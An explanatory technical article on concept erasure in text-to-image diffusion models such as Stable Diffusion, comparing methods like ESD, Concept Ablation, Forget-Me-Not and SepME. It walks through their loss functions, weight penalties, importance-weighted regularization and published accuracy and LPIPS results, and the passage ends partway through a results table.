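# Regularization and separable concept erasure in pretrained diffusion models

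## What does it mean to erase a concept from a diffusion model?

Concept erasure changes a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen artistic style, object, person or kind of content. The *target concept* is what the developer wants to remove, such as nudity or the style of Van Gogh. A *retained concept* is anything the model should still generate. Much of the published work edits Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of image generators. The usual motives are to protect copyright and privacy and to block explicit or violent images.

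A developer could instead filter the training data and train again, but this takes a lot of compute and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. A safety filter applied to the model's output takes far less compute, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch it off. Editing the weights directly takes minutes, and any copy of the edited weights includes the change.

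Erasing a concept is difficult because all concepts share the same weights. Training that suppresses Van Gogh's style can also alter Picasso's, or paintings in general, and this damage to retained concepts is called *spillover*. To limit spillover, researchers add regularization, which can be a penalty on the size of the weight change, a penalty on changed outputs, or a constraint on the directions in which the weights may move. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Separable Multi-concept Eraser (SepME), which gives each erased concept its own removable weight change. How well any such change can avoid spillover depends partly on causal separability, which means that the model can generate one concept's image features without depending on the value of another.

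### Denoising and the two predictions

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise in many small steps. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is almost the clean image at small $t$ and almost pure noise at $t = 1000$. A network with weights $\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate:

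$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step, it subtracts a scaled part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise. Stable Diffusion is a *latent* diffusion model, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller array, all the noising and denoising happens in that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

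A text-to-image model also takes a prompt $c$ as input, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ is its *noise prediction* for that prompt. The prompt influences the picture only through these predictions, so a method that changes them for "Van Gogh" at every step changes what the model draws for "Van Gogh".

Most models also learn to work without a prompt. In a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the training procedure discards the condition at random with some fixed probability and puts a null token in its place. Stable Diffusion uses the embedding of an empty string for this. The same network then gives two estimates for any noisy image, one for the prompt and one for the blank prompt $\varnothing$, and the second is the *empty-prompt prediction*. Classifier-free guidance combines them during sampling:

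$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. With $\alpha > 1$, the sampler goes past that prediction in the direction the prompt adds, so the images fit the prompt more closely and vary less.

The bracket in that formula is the *concept difference*:

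$$\Delta_\theta(c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)$$

Zhao and colleagues use it in SepME as the representation of a concept. It is a natural choice, because it is exactly what the words contribute over and above what the network would have done with no words at all. There is also a probabilistic reading. A noise prediction approximates the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image, multiplied by a negative constant $-\sigma$. By Bayes' rule $p(c \mid x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid c)/p(x_t)$, so for exact predictions

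$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\Delta(c)$$

Subtracting the concept difference thus moves the image in a direction that raises the probability an ideal classifier would assign to $c$. Ho and Salimans note that a trained network's outputs are not exact, and that the difference between two of them is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The concept difference also varies with the noisy image and the step, so a concept is not one fixed vector in this account. Because the difference depends on the whole prompt, the one for "Van Gogh painting" includes both what makes the image a painting and what makes it a Van Gogh, which matters when the aim is to remove only the latter.

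### Where the text enters

A separate text encoder turns the prompt into numbers before it reaches the denoising network. The model card for an early release, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes this encoder as a fixed, pretrained CLIP model, a network trained to match images with captions. In version 1.5, the text embedding $E$ is a table with 77 rows, one per token position, and 768 numbers in each row, according to the configuration in ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder*.

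The denoising network takes in $E$ through its cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes three things:

$$Q = \varphi(x_t)\,W_Q, \qquad K = E\,W_K, \qquad V = E\,W_V$$

Here $\varphi(x_t)$ stands for the network's current features of the noisy image, one row per image position. The layer compares every query in $Q$ with every key in $K$, and its output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

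The softmax gives each image position a weight for each of the 77 tokens, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values. A token's weights across all image positions form its attention map.

The query matrix acts on image features, while $W_K$ and $W_V$ act only on the prompt embedding $E$. These two matrices are the *key and value layers* (`to_k` and `to_v` in the code), and they are the preferred place for an erasure. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to $W_K$, the keys for a prompt change by $E\,\Delta W$ regardless of the image or the denoising step, so one can check which prompts the edit affects without generating images. But the empty prompt has an embedding too, so editing these layers can also shift the model's prediction for it.

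Whether to confine the edit to cross-attention is not fully settled. Gandikota and colleagues found that tuning cross-attention removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles nearly unchanged, while tuning the remaining layers also removed traces of his style from other artists' pictures. They recommended tuning the remaining layers to erase nudity because explicit images often come from prompts that never mention it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested both variants on 5,000 images with prompts of the form "<country> body" and found that the cross-attention edit removed more nudity. Nudity remained in 14.3 percent of images after that edit and in 43.3 percent after the edit to the remaining layers.

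### Two goals and four ways to set the target

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) says any erasure method must remove the target concept, which it calls "performance", and keep other concepts, which it calls "integrity". It defines forgetting as breaking the link between a concept's prompts and its visual content. A model can therefore forget a concept in this sense and still retain the visual knowledge, as long as the prompts no longer elicit it.

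Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), in *CoreUnlearn*, write the two demands as two terms of one objective. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, $c$ for the target prompt and $r$ for retained prompts, it reads

$$\min_\theta\; \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\| \;+\; \sum_r \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, r, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, r, t)\|$$

The sum can cover only prompts that someone has listed, so a retained concept missing from the list gets no direct protection. The first term requires choosing what noise the network should predict for the target prompt, since it will always predict some. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried simply training the model to do badly on the target, and found that closely related concepts deteriorated. Four methods from 2023 offer better solutions,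 and later work keeps returning to them.

**Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD)**, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, pushes away from the concept. They start from the distribution they want, in which an image becomes less likely the more it looks like $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Taking logarithms and gradients, and applying Bayes' rule as before, turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

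$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\Delta_{\theta_0}(c)$$

This is guidance with the sign reversed, and $\eta$ sets its strength. If training succeeds and the empty-prompt prediction doesn't change, the concept difference for the target becomes $-\eta$ times what it was, so a prompt for Van Gogh steers the image away from Van Gogh. Training needs no images, because the model being trained generates the noisy samples from the target prompt and a frozen copy supplies the two predictions. But the loss covers only the first half of the two-part goal. *CRCE* (2025) identifies ESD's key limitation as an objective that has no term for other concepts, related or unrelated.

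**Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD)**, from Kim and colleagues, aims at the blank prompt:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

The concept difference should go to zero, so that the target words have no more effect than an empty prompt. The stop-gradient operator, sg, means that training pulls the target-prompt prediction towards the empty-prompt one and not the reverse. The empty-prompt prediction can still drift, because both predictions come from the model under training and use the same weights. Kim and colleagues guard against this kind of damage by keeping a slow running average of the weights and using that average as the final model. For the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", the directly trained weights ended up giving photo-like images, while the averaged weights still gave paintings of sunflowers, but without his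 style. On the "body" prompts, SDD cut the share of nude images from 74.2 percent to 1.7 percent.

**Concept Ablation** replaces the target with something broader that the user picks, an *anchor* concept $a$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \mathrm{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t)\right]$$

An anchor concept replaces the target, so "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat" and a painting in the style of Van Gogh becomes a painting. Kumari and colleagues derive the loss by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between the images for the anchor and those for the target. The derivation calls for the original model's prediction on the anchor prompt, but to avoid keeping a second network in memory, they use the current model and assume that its prediction on that prompt changes little. They also add the ordinary training loss on anchor images,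 because the target prompt often contains the words of the anchor ("cat" in "Grumpy Cat") and erasing the target would otherwise degrade the anchor too. Kim and colleagues object that this is closer to substitution than to removal, and that some targets have no obvious anchor. For example, it is unclear what should replace "violence".

**Forget-Me-Not** sets no target prediction at all. Zhang and colleagues find the tokens of the target concept in the prompt and minimise the squared size of their attention maps, summed over the cross-attention layers:

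$$L = \sum_{\text{layers}} \|A_{[\text{target tokens}]}\|^2$$

If no image position gives attention weight to "Van Gogh", the values for those tokens contribute nothing to the image. Suppressing this attention can take as few as 35 optimisation steps, or about 30 seconds. The method doesn't specify what replaces the concept. Hong, Lee and Woo caution in *All but One* that forcing internal activations down can harm the representations that other concepts use.

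ESD and Concept Ablation are still standard baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares against both, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching models, a newer type of generator that predicts a velocity instead of noise.

### Measuring what went and what stayed

The most direct test uses a classifier. Researchers generate images with the edited model and record how often the classifier recognises the concept named in the prompt. Accuracy should be low for the target concept and high for retained concepts. The appropriate baseline is the classifier's accuracy on the original model's images, which can be below 100 percent and was 90.5 percent in the object tests of *CoreUnlearn*.

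Three other measures compare images without asking what they show.

- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) feeds two images through a pretrained vision network and measures the distance between the resulting features. Applied to the original and the edited model's images for one prompt, it is 0 when nothing has changed.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images and falls as layout and detail diverge.
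- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two whole collections of images by the statistics of their features, and lower means more alike. Some papers compare the edited model's output with real photographs, others with the original model's output, and the two kinds of number have little to do with each other.

FID against photographs is a weak check on retention. Hong and colleagues erased nudity with five methods, including their own, and measured FID against photographs from the COCO dataset. The scores ranged from 13.2 to 14.3, close to the original model's 13.6. But SSIM with the original model's images ranged from 0.231 for ESD to 0.762 for their own method, so some of the edited models were producing quite different pictures with little change in FID. In tests by Kim and colleagues, FID improved from 21.3 for the original model to 13.8 after erasure with ESD, so a better score does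 not show that an edited model has preserved the original's behavior.

A large change in images of the erased concept does not prove that the erasure succeeded, as the single-concept tests by Zhao and colleagues in the SepME paper show. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion and measured accuracy and LPIPS on both Van Gogh and Picasso prompts.

| Method | Van Gogh accuracy | Van Gogh LPIPS | Picasso accuracy | Picasso LPIPS |
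|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Forget-Me-Not, 20 steps | 0.500 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 0.256 |
| ESD | 0.320 | 0.472 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.900 | 0.190 |

LPIPS measures any difference between images, including changes in composition or subject that leave the style intact, so a high score doesn't show that a style has been erased. Forget-Me-Not changed the Van Gogh images most, but the classifier still recognised half of them. ESD and Concept Ablation changed them by almost the same amount, yet about a third remained recognisable after one and none after the other. ESD changed the Picasso images more than Concept Ablation did, but only Concept Ablation removed the style from some of them. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao and colleagues therefore judge erasure by accuracy and treat FID and LPIPS as supplementary.

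Classifier accuracy is an incomplete measure of erasure. The SepME tests use a style classifier trained on the original model's images, with ten classes (nine artists and a blank). It must assign every image to one of these classes, so a ruined image can count as a successful erasure, just as a good painting without the artist's style can. The result also holds only for the prompts tested. When Kumari and colleagues tuned only the text embedding, the model no longer produced the target concept when its name was spelled correctly, but small misspellings brought it back.

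## How does a penalty on weight changes limit the damage?

A *weight penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the *weight increment*, the difference between the edited and original weights. It is the simplest form of regularization for concept erasure because it requires no list of retained prompts and no extra images. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's behavior by keeping its weights close to their original values. A small linear example shows where this stops working.

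### An example with two embeddings

This example is the author's own calculation. Take one linear layer, such as a key or value layer, and two embeddings of length 1, written as rows: $t$ for the target concept and $r$ for a retained one. Their cosine similarity is $\rho$. An edit adds $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights, so the output changes by $t\,\Delta W$ for the target and by $r\,\Delta W$ for the retained concept. Suppose that erasure requires the target's output to change by some vector $d$. With a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$, the developer minimises

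$$\|t\,\Delta W - d\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

The solution is $\Delta W = t^\top d/(1+\lambda)$, which gives

$$t\,\Delta W = \frac{d}{1+\lambda}, \qquad r\,\Delta W = \frac{\rho\, d}{1+\lambda}$$

A stronger penalty shrinks the erasure and the spillover by the same factor. The ratio of spillover to erasure is $\rho$ for every $\lambda$, so the penalty changes the size of the edit but not its direction.

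Now add the requirement that $r\,\Delta W = 0$. The edit can then use only the part of $t$ that is perpendicular to $r$. That part has squared length $1-\rho^2$, and the result is

$$t\,\Delta W = \frac{d}{1+\lambda/(1-\rho^2)}, \qquad r\,\Delta W = 0$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two kinds of edit compare as follows, in fractions of $d$.

| Similarity $\rho$ | Edit | Erasure | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
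| 0.9 | Weight penalty only | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | Weight penalty and $r\,\Delta W = 0$ | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Weight penalty only | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | Weight penalty and $r\,\Delta W = 0$ | 0.90 | 0 |

If the concepts are not very similar, protecting the retained one barely reduces the erasure. At $\rho = 0.9$, it reduces the erasure by more than a quarter. A smaller $\lambda$ would recover this loss, but the edit would be larger. With $\lambda = 0$, both edits erase the target completely, and the one that leaves $r$ unchanged is 2.3 times as large as the one that damages it. A penalty on size therefore favours the harmful edit here. Small edits are still desirable, since a larger one can do more damage to a third, unprotected embedding.

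Stopping an edit early can reduce the damage even at a fixed ratio $\rho$, because people and classifiers still recognise a style until the image has changed by a certain amount. Suppose that Van Gogh's and Picasso's styles each disappear once the output has changed by 0.6$d$. At $\rho = 0.9$, an edit that changes Van Gogh's output by 0.6$d$ changes Picasso's by 0.54$d$, so it removes Van Gogh's style and Picasso's survives. If the edit continues to the full $d$, Picasso's output changes by 0.9$d$ and both styles are lost. A weight penalty can therefore reduce the damage by preventing overshoot, although it cannot make the edit more selective.

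### What a small edit guarantees

Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a theoretical argument for small edits. Their subject is a series of erasure requests, but the argument applies to a single edit too. Let $L$ be the loss on retained concepts, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ the weight increment. A second-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_0$ leads to

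$$|L(\theta_0+\Delta\theta) - L(\theta_0)| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|\,\|\Delta\theta\| + \tfrac12\,\|H\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Pretraining should leave the model near a minimum, where the gradient is small. To estimate the curvature, Lee and colleagues perturbed the original weights and measured how much the gradient changed relative to the perturbation. The estimates were tiny, so the retention loss changes slowly near the original weights.

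The inequality gives an upper limit on the damage, but an edit may do far less. The exact second-order term, $\frac12\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size, so two edits of equal size can cause very different amounts of damage. In the two-embedding example, an edit of any size leaves the retained output unchanged if $r\,\Delta W = 0$.

Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between how well the edited model retained a concept and how close that concept's text embedding was to the target's. General-purpose regularizers, such as a penalty on the size of each update, helped the model keep drawing objects after it had lost some styles. Other styles were much harder to preserve, and accuracy on them often dropped sharply even with regularization. The regularizers also helped when only one concept was erased,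 but they helped most in long sequences of requests.

### SepME's correlation loss

Zhao and colleagues combine a weight penalty with early stopping in the first part of SepME. This part, called G-CiRs ("generation of concept-irrelevant representations"), also works as an erasure method on its own.

G-CiRs compares the concept difference in the original model with the concept difference in the edited one, using the same noisy image, prompt and denoising step for both:

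$$L_{\text{cor}}(c) = \mathrm{Avg}\left[\Delta_{\theta_0}(c) \odot \Delta_{\theta}(c)\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, and Avg takes the mean of the products. Apart from a constant factor, this is the dot product of the two concept differences. The differences are identical before training, so the loss starts as the mean square of the concept difference, which is positive. It reaches zero when the two differences are perpendicular and becomes negative when the edited difference has a component opposite to the original one.

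A zero correlation does not determine what the edited model draws. The concept difference may have vanished, which is SDD's goal, or it may have turned into something unrelated to the target. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the method untargeted. When they erased three painters together and then prompted the model with the painters' names, the images contained few recognisable objects, which they consider normal for such a method. An anchor concept would better suit a developer who wants a plain painting in place of a Van Gogh.

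For $N$ target concepts, the full objective is

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\, L_{\text{cor}}(c_i) + \lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|_p \qquad \text{subject to } L_{\text{cor}}(c_i) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

The last term in the sum to be minimised is the weight penalty. The factors $\eta_i$ are balancing weights, which prevent a concept with a large correlation from dominating the training:

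$$\eta_i = \frac{|L_{\text{cor}}(c_1)|}{|L_{\text{cor}}(c_i)|}$$

Multiplying by $\eta_i$ gives every concept's loss the same magnitude as the first concept's. With a single target, $\eta_1 = 1$, so the balancing has no effect.

The constraint is needed because training can push the correlation loss below zero, which reverses the concept's influence. ESD does this on purpose. In SepME, Zhao and colleagues want to stop at zero, arguing that any further change would remove information unrelated to the target.

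It is hard to tell when the correlation has reached zero, since each training step uses a different image and a random denoising step, and the measured value varies a lot. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a running average:

$$L^{n}_{\text{mom}} = \alpha\, L^{n-1}_{\text{mom}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i\, L_{\text{cor}}(c_i)$$

With the default $\alpha = 0.9$, the average reflects roughly the last ten steps. Training stops as soon as the average falls to a threshold $\tau$, which is 0 by default.

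With several target concepts, this stopping rule is weaker than the constraint it replaces. The balancing weights give each term in the sum the same magnitude as the first concept's correlation, but each term keeps the sign of its own concept's correlation. With three concepts, two negative correlations make the sum negative even if the third correlation is still large and positive, so training can end before every correlation has reached zero.

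Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the correlation with the cosine between the two concept differences, which ignores their lengths, but no setting they tested gave satisfactory results. They argue that normalising each prediction distorts the direction of training because predictions differ greatly from one sample to the next.

### Results on painters and objects

For the 2024 tests of G-CiRs, Zhao and colleagues tuned all the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion for at most 1,000 steps. They erased Van Gogh, Picasso and Cézanne one at a time and measured accuracy on all three after each erasure. The test set had 250 images per painter, five for each of 50 random seeds. They measured weight change as the sum of the absolute changes divided by the number of layers.

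The table gives averages over the three erasures, calculated from the numbers in their paper. The retained columns cover the two painters who were not erased each time.

| Method | Target accuracy | Retained accuracy | Retained LPIPS | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not, 10 steps | 0.848 | 0.992 | 0.184 | 45.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not, 20 steps | 0.757 | 0.948 | 0.244 | 90.7 |
| ESD | 0.383 | 0.969 | 0.240 | 125.4 |
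| Concept Ablation | 0.012 | 0.789 | 0.223 | 153.9 |
| G-CiRs | 0.093 | 0.969 | 0.196 | 38.9 |

G-CiRs has the best combination of erasure and retention. It removed the target almost as thoroughly as Concept Ablation, but affected other concepts much less and changed the weights about a quarter as much.

The rest of the table gives less support to the idea that a small weight change protects other concepts. ESD changed the weights more than three times as much as G-CiRs, yet the classifier recognised the retained painters equally often after both, on average and for each of the six pairs of erased and retained painters. ESD's higher LPIPS shows that it altered the retained images more, but their styles remained recognisable. Ten steps of Forget-Me-Not changed the weights only slightly more than G-CiRs did, but left most of the target images recognisable. G-CiRs is therefore more accurate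 than ESD because it erases better, and its advantage in retention is limited to a closer match with the original images.

The balancing weights matter when there are several targets. Zhao and colleagues erased Van Gogh, Picasso and Cézanne in a single edit and tested the other styles as concepts to retain. After G-CiRs, accuracy was 0.224 for Van Gogh, zero for Picasso and Cézanne, and 0.958 for the other styles. Concept Ablation kept slightly more of the other styles (0.977), but half of the Cézanne images were still recognisable. Fifty steps of Forget-Me-Not erased the three painters about as well as G-CiRs but reduced accuracy on the other styles to 0.693. The weight change was 58.2 for G-CiRs, 153.8 for Concept Ablation and 243.5 for Forget-Me-Not.

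The results on objects are closer. Zhao and colleagues used nine of the ten classes in Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. They left out "cassette player" because the classifier recognised it less than half the time. They erased each class in turn and generated 250 images per class.

| Method | Erased class accuracy | Retained class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.93 |
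| Forget-Me-Not, 20 steps | 0.63 | 0.879 |
| Forget-Me-Not, 50 steps | 0.07 | 0.782 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.22 | 0.855 |
| G-CiRs | 0.17 | 0.847 |

Zhao and colleagues describe G-CiRs as having the best accuracy across the nine classes, but its accuracy on retained classes is slightly lower than Concept Ablation's. G-CiRs erases slightly more, and both methods lower accuracy on the retained classes by about eight percentage points. Results also vary widely between targets. Concept Ablation left no recognisable golf balls while G-CiRs left 32 percent, but G-CiRs did better on garbage trucks, leaving 40 percent compared with Concept Ablation's 58 percent.

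### How much depends on the stopping point

The paper reports no run of G-CiRs without the weight penalty or with a different $\lambda$, so its results do not show how much the penalty contributes. Early stopping also keeps the weight change small. Zhao and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At their rate of $10^{-6}$, a thousand steps can move a weight by only about 0.001.

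Varying the threshold $\tau$ changes the results considerably. In the table, the accuracies in bold are for the erased painter.

| Erased | $\tau$ | Van Gogh | Picasso | Cézanne | Other styles | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.001 | **0.684** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 24.3 |
| Van Gogh | 0 | **0.456** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 36.2 |
| Van Gogh | −0.0005 | **0.228** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 43.2 |
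| Van Gogh | −0.001 | **0.092** | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.976 | 51.6 |
| Picasso | 0.0005 | 0.956 | **1.000** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| Picasso | 0.00005 | 0.924 | **0.084** | 1.000 | 0.976 | 27.6 |
| Picasso | 0 | 0.908 | **0.052** | 1.000 | 0.952 | 36.9 |
| Picasso | −0.0005 | 0.044 | **0.000** | 0.000 | 0.812 | 65.0 |
| Cézanne | 0.0001 | 0.772 | 1.000 | **0.276** | 0.976 | 23.5 |
| Cézanne | 0 | 0.908 | 1.000 | **0.000** | 0.912 | 36.6 |
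| Cézanne | −0.00005 | 0.636 | 0.852 | **0.000** | 0.904 | 41.2 |
| Cézanne | −0.0001 | 0.272 | 0.852 | **0.000** | 0.832 | 45.8 |

When Picasso is the target, the default threshold of 0 leaves about 5 percent of his images recognisable. Lowering it to −0.0005 removes those too, but accuracy on Van Gogh falls from 0.908 to 0.044 and accuracy on Cézanne from 1.000 to zero. When Van Gogh is the target, the lower threshold is harmless and works better than the default, at which the classifier still recognises 45.6 percent of his images, compared with 32 percent after ESD.

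In Zhao and colleagues' main comparison, the Van Gogh figure of 0.228 comes from the run with $\tau = -0.0005$, while the Picasso and Cézanne figures use the default threshold. Zhao and colleagues identify these thresholds as the best based on the same accuracy figures that they report as results. The main comparison therefore shows what G-CiRs achieves when someone uses the test results to pick the stopping point for each concept. To find a good threshold for a new concept, a developer would have to generate and classify images at several thresholds, and include retained concepts in the test to notice a collapse like the one after the Picasso erasure.

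No single threshold suits every concept, partly because $L_{\text{cor}}$ has no natural scale. It starts at the mean square of the concept difference, which is larger for prompts that change the noise prediction more. With $\tau = 0.0005$, training on Picasso stopped after barely changing the weights. Training on Van Gogh had already changed them considerably by the time it reached a threshold of 0.001, which suggests that $L_{\text{cor}}$ starts much higher for Van Gogh. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao and colleagues later made the stopping rule relative to the size of the concept difference. Training ends when the part of the difference they want to remove has moved by more than 3 percent of the whole difference's length. They also replaced the weight penalty with a penalty on changes in the empty-prompt prediction.

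The threshold results also show that edits of similar size can do very different amounts of damage. Erasing Van Gogh with a weight change of 43.2 left Picasso and Cézanne fully recognisable, but erasing Cézanne with a weight change of 45.8 reduced Van Gogh's accuracy to 0.272. A limit on weight change strict enough to protect Van Gogh in the second case would have stopped the first edit while many of its target images were still recognisable. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, though. When Cézanne is the target, Van Gogh's accuracy rises from 0.772 to 0.908 as $\tau$ falls from 0.0001 to 0, even though the edit gets larger.

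### Penalties weighted by importance

A penalty can take direction into account if it charges more for changing some weights than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation. Their problem was the reverse of erasure: a network that has learned task A should learn task B without forgetting A. They train on task B with the loss

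$$L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B alone, $\delta_i$ is the distance that weight $i$ has moved since the end of task A, and $F_i$ is the weight's importance to task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given the data from task A, some weight settings are more probable than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this distribution by a Gaussian centred on the learned weights, which turns its logarithm into a quadratic penalty. The factors $F_i$ are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. Each is the squared derivative of the log-probability of the data with respect to weight $i$, averaged over examples. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix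 of second derivatives of the loss, so $F_i$ estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when weight $i$ changes.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared this penalty with one that treats all weights equally. They made a series of tasks by shuffling the pixels in images of handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. A network with no penalty learned each new task but quickly forgot the previous ones. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network forgot much less of the first task but could not learn the second properly, because the penalty also held back weights that the first task hardly used. With the importance-weighted penalty, the network learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones.

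The two-embedding example shows why this can improve on a plain norm (this is again the author's own calculation). Add a second penalty, $\mu\,\|r\,\Delta W\|^2$, which charges only for the part of the edit that affects the retained embedding. The ratio of spillover to erasure becomes

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-\kappa)}{1-\rho^2\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0$, the ratio of spillover to erasure is $\rho$, as before. It falls as $\mu$ grows and reaches zero in the limit, where the edit satisfies $r\,\Delta W = 0$. For $\rho = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1$, the edit achieves 0.725 of the erasure with a spillover of 0.225, so the ratio is 0.31, while a plain norm penalty of any strength cannot bring it below 0.9.

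Elastic weight consolidation achieves this only in part, because it assigns each weight its own importance value and does not account for how weights act together. In the example, every weight in row $i$ of the layer has importance $r_i^2$. If $r$ has a single nonzero coordinate, the importance-weighted penalty is exactly the one just described. But if all coordinates of $r$ have the same magnitude, every weight has the same importance, the penalty reduces to a plain norm, and the ratio is again 0.9. The method therefore helps to the extent that the target and the retained concepts depend on different individual weights.

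Similar tasks may depend on many of the same weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap between the Fisher matrices of two digit tasks. When the tasks differed only in a small square of shuffled pixels, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When most of the image differed, the overlap shrank in the early layers but remained near the output. Two painters' styles are probably more like the first case, so the weights most useful for erasing Van Gogh's style may also be important for Picasso's.

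### Selective Amnesia

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) applies elastic weight consolidation to erasure. It starts from weights that fit both the data to forget and the data to keep, then uses Bayes' rule to remove the contribution of the data to forget. The resulting objective lowers the probability of the target's images, while a penalty scaled by each weight's importance keeps the weights near their original values.

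Lowering that probability directly does not work well, because diffusion training provides only a lower bound on it, and reducing the bound does not necessarily reduce the probability. When Heng and Soh tried this on a small generator of handwritten digits, the model still drew the digit they wanted to remove, and the other digits got worse. They instead train the model to produce replacement images for the target prompt, and they prove that under idealised conditions this cannot raise the probability of the original images. The probability falls further when the replacement images differ more from the originals.

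*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) restates the objective in terms of noise predictions. With the signs arranged for minimisation, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t)\|^2$$

The first term trains on the replacement images, which come from a distribution $q$. The last term is *generative replay*. Before the erasure, the original model generates images for retained prompts, and the edited model trains on them so that it can still produce such images. The developer can also use these stored images to calculate the importances $F_i$, and so does not need the original training data.

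Heng and Soh tested how much the penalty and the replay each contribute, using a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They erased "airplane" by training the model to produce random pixels for that class. They then measured FID against real photographs for the nine retained classes, and how much probability a classifier assigned to "airplane" when shown the model's images for the erased class.

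| Setting | FID, retained classes | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 0.979 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 19.3 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.08 | 0.156 |
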